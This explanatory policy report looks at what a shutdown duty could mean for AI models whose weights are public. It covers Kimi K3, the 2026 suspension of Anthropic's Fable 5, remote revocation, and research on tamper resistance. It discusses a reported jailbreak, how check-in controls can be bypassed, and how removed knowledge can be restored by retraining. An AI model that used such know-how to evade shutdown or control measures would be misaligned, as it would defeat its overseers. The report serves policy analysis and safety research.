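# What a Shutdown Requirement Can Mean for AI Models Whose Weights Have Been Released

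## Model weights, copies and what there is to switch off

A shutdown requirement legally obliges the developer of an AI model to be able to stop that model from running. The California bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained one, and the idea has reappeared in different wording in later bills and laws. The duty is easy to picture for a chatbot that runs only in its developer's data centers, but much harder for a model that its developer has published as a file for anyone to download. By the time someone orders a shutdown, copies may be on machines in dozens of countries, and the developer will not know who owns most of those machines. What "shut down" could mean for those copies depends on what a model physically is and what a copy needs to run.

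### What a model consists of

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, combines them with a huge set of fixed numbers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The fixed numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training finds good values for them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys ends up in the weights, so anyone who has them can use the model without paying to develop it.

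Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. It requires the weights, a program that carries out the calculation, and chips with enough memory and speed. Anyone who has these can run the model without any contact with the developer.

A file of weights does nothing by itself, much as a music file makes no sound without a player. It holds numbers and contains no instructions that could check the date or contact a server. Only the inference program could do such things, and the holder chooses that program. For example, at least two free inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, can run Kimi K3, a large model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3's design breaks many of the assumptions built into such programs, but LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced that SGLang could run the model from the day the weights came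 out. The instructions in vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) consist mainly of an ordinary command that holders type on their own machines.

Developers sometimes ship program code alongside the weights, and vLLM's command for K3 includes a setting that allows such code to run. But the holder decides whether to use that setting, so a shutdown feature contained only in the accompanying software would work only while the holder kept using that software.

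### Hosted models, open-weight models and derivatives

A hosted model runs on servers operated by the developer or its partners. Users send text and receive answers over a network, but the weights stay on those servers, so the developer can cut off one customer, change the model quickly or shut it down altogether.

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights "are released for anyone to download and run" (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). People often call such models open source, but that usually overstates what has been released. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI asks for. Someone would need that account to rebuild a model from scratch but not to run it, so the weights are what matter for shutdown.

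Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, data and code. Some hosted services let customers train their own variant of a model, but the variant stays on the host's servers and the host can still switch it off. At the next step of the scale, the weights can be downloaded, and the host can no longer switch off every copy.

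A developer can lose the ability to end public use of its model within two weeks of launching it. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, to users of its app and programming interface on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Until then, the company could have ended all public use by closing its own service. Outside hosts can start offering a model soon after its weights are released. On the day K3's weights came out, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already listed seven providers offering it.

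K3.1 Pro is also an example of a derivative, a model made by modifying another model's weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is K3 with a good deal of further training. Moonshot made this derivative itself, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can make one, and many people do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, by mid-2025. Derivatives complicate any shutdown order because each is a different file with different weights, often under a different name. Researchers have techniques for inferring which model another was derived from, but Bengio and colleagues judge that mapping these relationships thoroughly would take large-scale projects. Whoever writes an order to shut down "the model" has to decide whether it covers derivatives,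 and if it does, someone has to find them.

### Kimi K3 in terabytes and chips

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, gives 2.8 trillion parameters stored in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits, or half a byte, for each number:

2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

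The real download is a little bigger, 1.56 terabytes by Willison's account. Part of the difference is that MXFP4 stores one extra byte for every block of 32 numbers to record their common scale, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot keeps in a more precise format.

A file of that size fits on a two-terabyte drive of the kind sold for home computers. It takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Each further copy takes the same few hours and is identical to the original.

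Running K3 at any reasonable speed requires holding the weights in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do AI calculations, with room left for the work in progress. vLLM estimated that this takes 1,680 gigabytes, about a hundred times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Its instructions call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They also describe a setup with two servers of eight H200 chips each. A single H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes, which is too little.

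K3's design does not get around this. Most of its weights are divided into 896 blocks, called experts, and only 16 of them work on any given token, so each step uses about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but little memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be available. Eight chips is also just the minimum. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends linked systems of 64 or more accelerators for efficient service.

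Copying the weights is easy and hard to detect, while running a model of this size for many users takes expensive equipment, most of it in data centers. Some proposals therefore target chips, or the companies that rent them out, rather than the files.

The argument is weaker for smaller models. A model of 20 billion parameters, about the size of the smaller of the two that OpenAI released in August 2025, takes up roughly 10 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits on a good home graphics card. A switch built into one manufacturer's chips would also not affect models running on another's, and several companies make suitable chips. vLLM's instructions cover accelerators from both AMD and Nvidia, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Huawei had announced support for that model on its own Atlas and Ascend systems.

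### Why nobody can take a release back

Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are public there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies." Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which the report counts as a significant barrier for casual misusers, who may not know where else to look. Removal does little against a determined person if somebody has already saved the file or posted it elsewhere.

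Repairs run into the same problem. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. Products that other companies have built on the old version keep its flaws.

Legal terms are of limited help. Most open-weight models come with a license, and K3's requires larger companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A developer can sue over a breach of the license, but the license does not prevent anyone from running the model. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the license prohibited it.

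This finding covers models released in the usual way, as plain numbers that any suitable program can read. Several proposals would change what the developer releases, or the hardware that runs it, so that a copy would depend on something its holder does not control. The finding does not refute those designs, but it does mean they come too late for every model already published in the usual way, including K3 and K3.1 Pro.

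### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models. If they were years behind, a shutdown power that reached only hosted models might be enough for practical purposes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

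The lag depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had come out. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that drew on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones, so a headline figure may understate the lag. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

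A general score also doesn't show how models differ in particular skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, so K3.1 Pro may trail by more than three months in hacking. Still, if a government ordered a hosted model offline because of a dangerous capability, the recent pattern suggests that a downloadable model of similar general ability would follow within about half a year, with the same capability unless its developer had deliberately held it back.

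### Five meanings of shutdown, and what to ask of each

A law that tells developers to be able to shut a model down could have any of these in mind:

- The developer stops the model on its own servers and those of its partners, as in the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026.
- The developer ends the ability of downloaded copies to run, by sending them a signal or by ceasing to send one (remote revocation).
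- The developer releases the weights in encrypted or otherwise locked form, and they run only with a cryptographically signed permission (a usage authorization).
- The chips themselves stop working, or stop running certain models, when permission is missing or someone withdraws it.
- Authorities, hosting sites or the companies that rent out computers get the people who hold copies to stop running them, or stop them by cutting off their machines.

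These differ so much that a yes-or-no answer to "can this model be shut down?" is not very informative. Four narrower questions distinguish them better.

A shutdown measure may reach only some of a model's copies, which include the developer's own, downloaded ones, derivatives, and possibly stolen ones. Theft could give strangers the weights of a model that its developer had only hosted, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

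For some of the five meanings, a duty that starts when something goes wrong starts too late, because the means of shutdown must be in place before the weights are released or the chip is sold. A developer can stop its own servers without having planned for it, but it cannot add a lock to a file that other people already have, and a chipmaker cannot add an off switch to a chip it has already sold.

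A stop signal can fail because the holder of the weights is offline or because the holder is unwilling to comply. A computer with no connection never receives the signal, even if its owner would obey it. A designer can address this with a dead-man's switch, which stops the system unless permission keeps arriving, but this also stops the system for honest users who lose their connection. An unwilling holder is harder to deal with, because that person may try to remove the switch.

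Legislators usually place the shutdown duty on the developer. Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed K3, does not control most of what could stop a running copy. The chips may come from Nvidia, AMD or Huawei, outside groups maintain the inference programs, and any number of hosts can run the model.

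## Halting a model on its developer's own servers

Halting a hosted model means refusing users' requests to it. For example, a request to one of Anthropic's Claude models through Google Cloud carries the customer's credentials and goes to a web address containing the model's name, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. The operator can use the credentials to block one customer, or the address to block all requests for that model. This is the simplest of the five meanings of shutdown, and the US government tested it in practice in June 2026.

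### From blocking one user to withdrawing the model

An early account of what a developer can do came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in September 2023. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed from the way security teams plan for cyberattacks and sorted the available steps into five groups:

| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list |
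| Throttle | Caps the number of prompts, users or connected applications |
| Restrict capabilities | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take in, or stops customers from training their own variants |
| Restrict uses | Bars high-stakes applications, offers only a narrower version, or cuts the model off from outside tools |
| Shut down | Withdraws the model from the market, cuts power to its servers, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review approves |

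A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company limits how many prompts each customer can send per hour but exempts emergency services and energy firms. Throttling is suited to preventing harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation, while a filter is suited to narrow dangers, such as designs for a biological weapon.

Returning to an earlier version keeps customers' software working, though somewhat less well, but it helps only if the older model lacks the fault. When a developer cannot tell whether it does, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing earlier versions too.

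Someone also has to decide in time to halt the model. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, and the paper cites this as a reason to let some restrictions trigger automatically. For faults that no trigger covers, it cites Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to pause the line. It does not specify who inside an AI company should have that power.

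O'Brien and colleagues excluded openly released models from their analysis because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" for such models. They therefore recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, and that policymakers explore whether they could require this for high-risk models. They also worried that a company might hesitate to withdraw a model if it expected open models to catch up soon and undo the benefit of withdrawing it.

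There were few actual shutdowns for the paper to draw on. Its examples were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company pulled after 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, which lasted three days. Neither had been around long enough for many services to depend on it.

### When a cloud partner serves the model

Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the arrangements differ in who runs the servers. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it both through a platform that Anthropic operated and through Amazon's own service, Bedrock (AWS, 2026). Google manages one version of its Claude service itself. For that version, it sets the rate limits, governs how customers' data is handled and decides when to retire each model, which may be on a different date from Anthropic's.

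When a partner runs the servers, the developer asks the partner to stop the model. On the night of June 12, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Claude Fable 5 "for all users in all regions", according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Another company may also offer the model inside its own product. GitHub offered Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, and suspended it there the same day (GitHub, 2026).

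Both companies cooperated quickly, but a slow or unwilling partner could have kept the model running for its own customers. O'Brien and colleagues had advised developers to require in advance that any partner holding the weights carry out the developer's decisions. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to check whether any vendor was still passing their requests to the suspended models.

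### Stopping a model leaves it intact

Cutting off access to a model, or even cutting the power, leaves its weights in storage, so the operator can load them again. If the alarm turns out to be false, the developer has lost only some business and goodwill. Deletion is permanent if the developer finds every backup and every partner's copy, and nobody can then steal or restart the model. But deletion would also destroy a very expensive asset and prevent engineers from studying the model to find out what had gone wrong.

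The June case shows that "the model" may not correspond to a distinct set of weights. Anthropic had released two products, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small number of partners working on cyberdefense. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model and that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Two weeks into the suspension, the government let Mythos 5 return for selected organizations while Fable 5 stayed off, so the same underlying model was available to some customers under one name but to nobody outside the company under the other. An order to delete "Fable 5" would have been hard to carry out without destroying Mythos 5 too.

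### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to a source at Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but they stayed up.

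At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national could have access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg News. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. The AWS notice went up at 9:26 p.m., according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), and Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

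Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, noted that people sign up with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality, and that anyone can disguise their location with a commercial VPN. Location would have been the wrong test anyway, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. A request from a business customer's internal software could also come from any of its employees.

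Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew all this and used export law to force a complete withdrawal. That would fit with their call earlier that day, when they had asked for one.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for organizations on a list attached to a second letter. This was the approved-list step from the 2023 paper, and it avoided the nationality problem only because he also exempted those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

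Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on July 1, 19 days after the suspension, and the company promised to restore it on the three partner clouds as quickly as possible. It had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and that blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often than before. Anthropic also made commitments to the government, including early access to future models for testing.

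### Two accounts of the reason

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's reasons the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem. The news outlet Semafor also reported, citing an unnamed source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed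 the jailbreak.

Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities this exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. Sources on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected.

Both sides' accounts imply that Anthropic kept the models up after officials asked it to take them down. The two sides disagree about whether the flaw justified the request, and the public evidence on that question favors Anthropic. The company later tested weaker models and found that several could find the same vulnerabilities and all could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the questions any defender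 would ask. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's AI center agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone it had given the report to, and none of it addresses the suspicion about China.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department tell a single company it needs a license, without first publishing a rule. That regulation concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners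 of every nationality.

It was harder to determine whether someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export at all. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought export law fitted the weights best, since they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights of a hosted model would apply to some of Anthropic's foreign employees and not to ordinary users.

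The department could answer that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on many collected answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also notes an exception for widely disseminated software, which seems to fit a published weights file even better than a hosted model.

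Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

Many critics accepted that a government might need such a power but objected to how this one had used it. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained that there had been no published threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest the decision. The R Street Institute warned that other countries would now see reliance on American models as a liability.

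### What the suspension achieved

Anthropic disagreed with the order but carried it out quickly, both on its own servers and through its partners. About four hours passed between the letter's arrival and the AWS notice, including some time spent on talks with the administration.

The shutdown was also very coarse. The order concerned foreign nationals and the underlying worry was hacking, but everyone lost access to the models for every purpose. The eventual remedy, a filter aimed at one kind of request, was much closer in scale to the reported problem. But the filter took more than two weeks to arrive, and a developer facing a more serious flaw might reasonably want everything off while it builds a remedy.

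The shutdown harmed lawful users. More than 80 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, called it reckless because it took tools away from defenders. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. Two things limited the harm: Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers had something to switch to, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, the same as Galactica. The case therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if a developer withdrew a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year.

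The order did not affect open-weight models. Krikorian pointed out that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code in the week of the ban and that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. He conceded that these releases did not prove parity with Mythos. But the order was based on what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and Kimi K2.7 was among the models that did the same in Anthropic's tests. Anyone could therefore download a model with that capability throughout the 19 days. In July, a separate public debate began over whether to ban Chinese open-weight models.

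### Where control of the servers runs out

The developer's switch has no effect on stolen weights that someone runs elsewhere. Stolen access is a smaller problem because the model still runs on servers where the operator can shut intruders out. This was the case in April 2026, when, according to Tom's Hardware, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach Mythos while it was still restricted. The developer can only partly stop distillation, which is training another model on the original model's answers. Closing the accounts used to collect the answers stops the collection but does not affect a model already trained on them.

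Dependence also weakens the switch by making people reluctant to use it. O'Brien and colleagues warned that in some industries a sudden shutdown could kill people, and they wanted contracts to require a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Governments are reluctant too. Krikorian quotes a national-security memo in which the same administration insisted that no company should be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to "disable or degrade" AI systems the military depends on.

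Copies outside the developer's control can also make hosted models harder to protect. In another scenario from the 2023 paper, someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and people use the model to attack the filters on a second company's hosted model. The second company immediately withdraws its own model. It cannot withdraw the leaked one, so it obtains a copy and trains its defenses against it.

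## Remote revocation of copies already downloaded

A developer that wants to stop a copy on somebody else's computer can use the license the holder accepted, the software the holder runs, or the weights themselves. All three can help with holders who cooperate. For holders who don't, researchers have tested only the third in experiments. Those experiments measure how hard it is to teach a copy something harmful, and none of them shows anyone stopping a copy from running.

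### A legal right to stop use

At least one license is written as if remote revocation were already possible. Clause 7 of the license for the BLOOM language models, released by the research collaboration BigScience (2022), gives BigScience the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that breaks the terms. It also lets BigScience update the model electronically and asks users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

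The clause permits BigScience to restrict use but gives it no means of doing so. BigCode, which adapted a later version of the license for its code-writing models, acknowledged in its guide to the new terms, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, that the model has "no built-in mechanism for it to be restricted." BigCode could revoke only a customer's key to a hosted version. It also dropped the duty to keep up with the latest version from its license.

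Meta's most recent Llama license, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, makes the holder responsible for deleting copies. Meta may end the agreement if the holder breaches any term, and the holder must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials." The earlier Llama 3.2 license has the same clause.

Suppose Meta learns that somebody is using Llama 4 for a purpose the license forbids. It has to identify the user, tell them the agreement is over, and wait for them to delete their files. If they refuse, Meta has to sue them in a court with jurisdiction over them and win. The model can keep running all this time, and even afterward Meta can't easily check that every backup is gone. The first letter may well be enough to make a large company with lawyers and assets comply, but Meta may never identify an anonymous downloader.

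BigScience's clause also covers only use that violates the license, and clause 2 of that license otherwise grants an irrevocable copyright license. Meta's clause covers only holders who have broken a term. But a government would probably order a shutdown because the model itself had turned out to be dangerous, and a hospital that had followed every term would not have triggered either clause. A developer could write a license that ended whenever the developer issued a safety notice, but neither of these licenses includes such a term.

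Responsible AI Licenses, an initiative that promotes licenses like BigScience's, argues in *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* that use restrictions deter people even when nobody is enforcing them, because someone could enforce them at any time. It also warns that these restrictions might not be enough to prevent some misuse of openly released models.

Meta has since released a model under a license that does not give it even the legal right to make people who misuse the model delete their copies. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model released under the standard software license Apache 2.0. Apache 2.0 does not restrict what people use the software for, and its copyright license is irrevocable.

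### Software that checks in with its developer

Many commercial programs contact their maker to confirm that a subscription is still valid. A developer could release a model with an inference program that works the same way:

1. Before loading the weights, the program sends a request to the developer's server that identifies the model version and the copy.
2. The server checks whether the developer has revoked that version or that copy.
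3. If not, the server returns a digitally signed permission with an expiry time. The program verifies the signature and starts the model.
4. When the permission expires, the program stops the model unless it has obtained a new one.

To revoke a release, the developer stops issuing permissions, which makes this a dead-man's switch.

The lifetime of a permission determines how fast revocation works. If permissions last 24 hours and copies renew them at times spread evenly over the day, half the running copies stop within 12 hours of a revocation and the rest within 24. One-hour permissions would stop every copy within an hour, but an hour-long outage at the developer's server would also stop every copy. Thirty-day permissions would let copies keep running through outages and long periods offline, but a dangerous model could then run for up to a month after revocation. A designer could instead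 let the program run unless the server refuses permission, but revocation would then miss every copy that is offline.

For holders who cooperate, remote revocation through a server would work better than a license. The developer wouldn't need to know who they were, and a hospital's IT department wouldn't have to follow the news to learn that the developer had revoked a model. But it would also have drawbacks for holders. The server's operator could see when each copy was running and probably roughly where. If the developer went out of business, every copy would stop. And anyone who gained control of the server, by hacking it or pressuring the company, could turn off a whole country's copies at once.

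Like any control in the accompanying software, the check affects only holders who keep using that program. On the day Muse Glimmer was released, Hugging Face and Meta made the model work in at least three separate inference programs: transformers, llama.cpp and vLLM. A check-in step in a fourth program from Meta would not have affected those three. Makers of derivatives also choose what software to publish with their models.

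Many holders would choose another program for innocent reasons. Verdict reported that Meta presents Muse Glimmer as a model for a Mac or a PC with a single consumer graphics card, in contrast to the usual dependence on cloud services and network access. A compulsory check-in would take away much of what such users want. To make the check binding, a developer would have to encrypt the weights so that other programs couldn't read them.

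### Controls trained into the weights

The weights are the only part of a release that every holder needs, so several research groups have tried to build restrictions into them. In some of this work, called "self-destructing models," the developer trains a model so that later attempts to teach it a particular harmful task go badly. Despite the name, these models do not erase themselves on command. Researchers call the broader property tamper resistance, meaning how well a restriction survives deliberate changes to the weights.

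The developer has to build these restrictions in before release and can't add or activate them later, because it has no further contact with the downloaded copy. If a model built to resist learning dangerous virology turns out six months later to be dangerous at hacking, the developer can't extend the restriction to hacking. The copy also keeps running and can still do everything else it could do before, so even a perfectly tamper-resistant model would fail a legal test that required every copy to stop.

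Much of the earlier work modified models that had already finished their main training. In unlearning, for example, the developer trains such a model to lose a piece of knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the November 2025 update to the first *International AI Safety Report* that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques. A common explanation is that unlearning hides the knowledge without removing it, so a little more training brings it back.

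### Leaving the knowledge out

If hiding a model's knowledge doesn't last, a developer can try to keep that knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. (They are a different team from the O'Brien, Ee and Williams of *Deployment corrections*.) They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on the full collection of documents, and others on the same collection without documents related to biological threats.

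The filter first searched each document for terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents passed at this stage. A small AI classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough listed terms, about 8% of the main training collection.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons-related biology. Some of the questions were too easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore kept only questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did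 no better than chance on the added version. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps on about 305 million tokens of biology text. That was more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training, which had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The team reported limits to the method. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and no combination of defenses in the study withstood the strongest combined attack. Filtering also seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for changing general behavior, since other groups' models trained on data with the toxic text removed were not consistently safer. The test models were small, were not trained as chatbots, and performed worse than other open models of their size.

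Developers already use the approach. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, the experiment on 6.9-billion-parameter models provides little evidence of how well this holds up in a model 400 times larger.

### Whether missing knowledge guarantees anything

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that even if information is absent from a model's weights, putting it back is not guaranteed to take a lot of work. The earlier *Deep Ignorance* result had seemed to suggest that it would.

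They measured information content by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. In their counterexample, a model takes an input x that is either −1 or +1, and the right answer is x itself. The model outputs a × x, where a is its only weight, and the developer releases it with a = 0. It then outputs 0 for every input, so its outputs contain no information about the right answer. The usual measure of its error is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model then answers every input correctly. A rule based only on missing information therefore cannot guarantee that relearning takes more than one step.

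The released model in this example lacks an answer but still has everything it needs to learn that answer quickly. A large model that was never trained on text about a dangerous virus may be in a similar position, because it was still trained on a great deal of ordinary biology.

Rosati and colleagues also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. Different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs and yet respond differently to further training, so the team compared the original models with equivalent versions of them. After 293 training updates, averaged over three runs, accuracy on the material used for training was:

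| Model | Accuracy on training material | Accuracy on held-out material |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent version | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The filtered model's apparent resistance to the training material disappeared. The team could also produce an equivalent version of the unfiltered model that learned more slowly than the filtered model as released. They concluded that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once this effect is taken into account.

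That conclusion is slightly stronger than the results support. On held-out material, which is the better test of whether a model has learned the subject, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6 but didn't close. The retest was also far shorter than the original 10,000 steps, and the paper notes that its exact mathematics covers only the simplest kind of training and that filtering can still be useful. The results mostly undermine the step count as a measure. "Resisted 10,000 steps" describes one version of a model under one kind of training, so a regulator couldn't treat it as a property of the model.

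### Making harmful lessons hard to learn

If resistance depends on how a model responds to training, a developer might try to change that response directly, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Training computes a gradient, which indicates how much and in which direction each weight should change to reduce the model's error. Where the gradient is close to zero, training barely changes the weights.

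The models studied contain many small gates, each of which turns an input u into an output along a fixed curve. The gradient passing through a gate is proportional to the slope of that curve. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, but its size is only about 0.0004 at u = −10, so almost none of the training signal gets through there. In this method, the developer briefly trains a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and notes which gates become more active. The developer then discards the copy and trains the original model further to push those gates toward the flat part of the curve, while other terms in the training objective suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal ability.

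Li and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the first, which covered biology and hacking, they applied a defense to a 7-billion-parameter model that already had the knowledge, then tried to restore what it had lost. In the second, they trained the model on facts it had never seen about a set of authors and measured how much of the answers it could reproduce. The scores below come from the fifth checkpoint of the retraining, and lower scores mean the defense worked better.

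| Test | No defense | Gradient sealing | Best of eight other defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 65.36 | 34.13 | 34.83 |
| Hacking questions | 43.83 | 30.23 | 31.08 |
| Author facts, Llama 1B, defender had a different sample | 16.33 | 12.40 | 12.93 |
| Author facts, Qwen 9B, defender had a different sample | 90.92 | 92.85 | 92.90 |
| Author facts, Qwen 9B, defender had the same sample | 90.92 | 45.08 | 48.08 |

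In the biology test, gradient sealing did much better than no defense but only slightly better than an existing method. In the two rows for Qwen 9B, it halved the score when the defender had prepared against the same facts that the attacker later used, but it made no useful difference when the two had different facts about the same authors. A real developer would be in the second position, since it can't know what material somebody will use after release.

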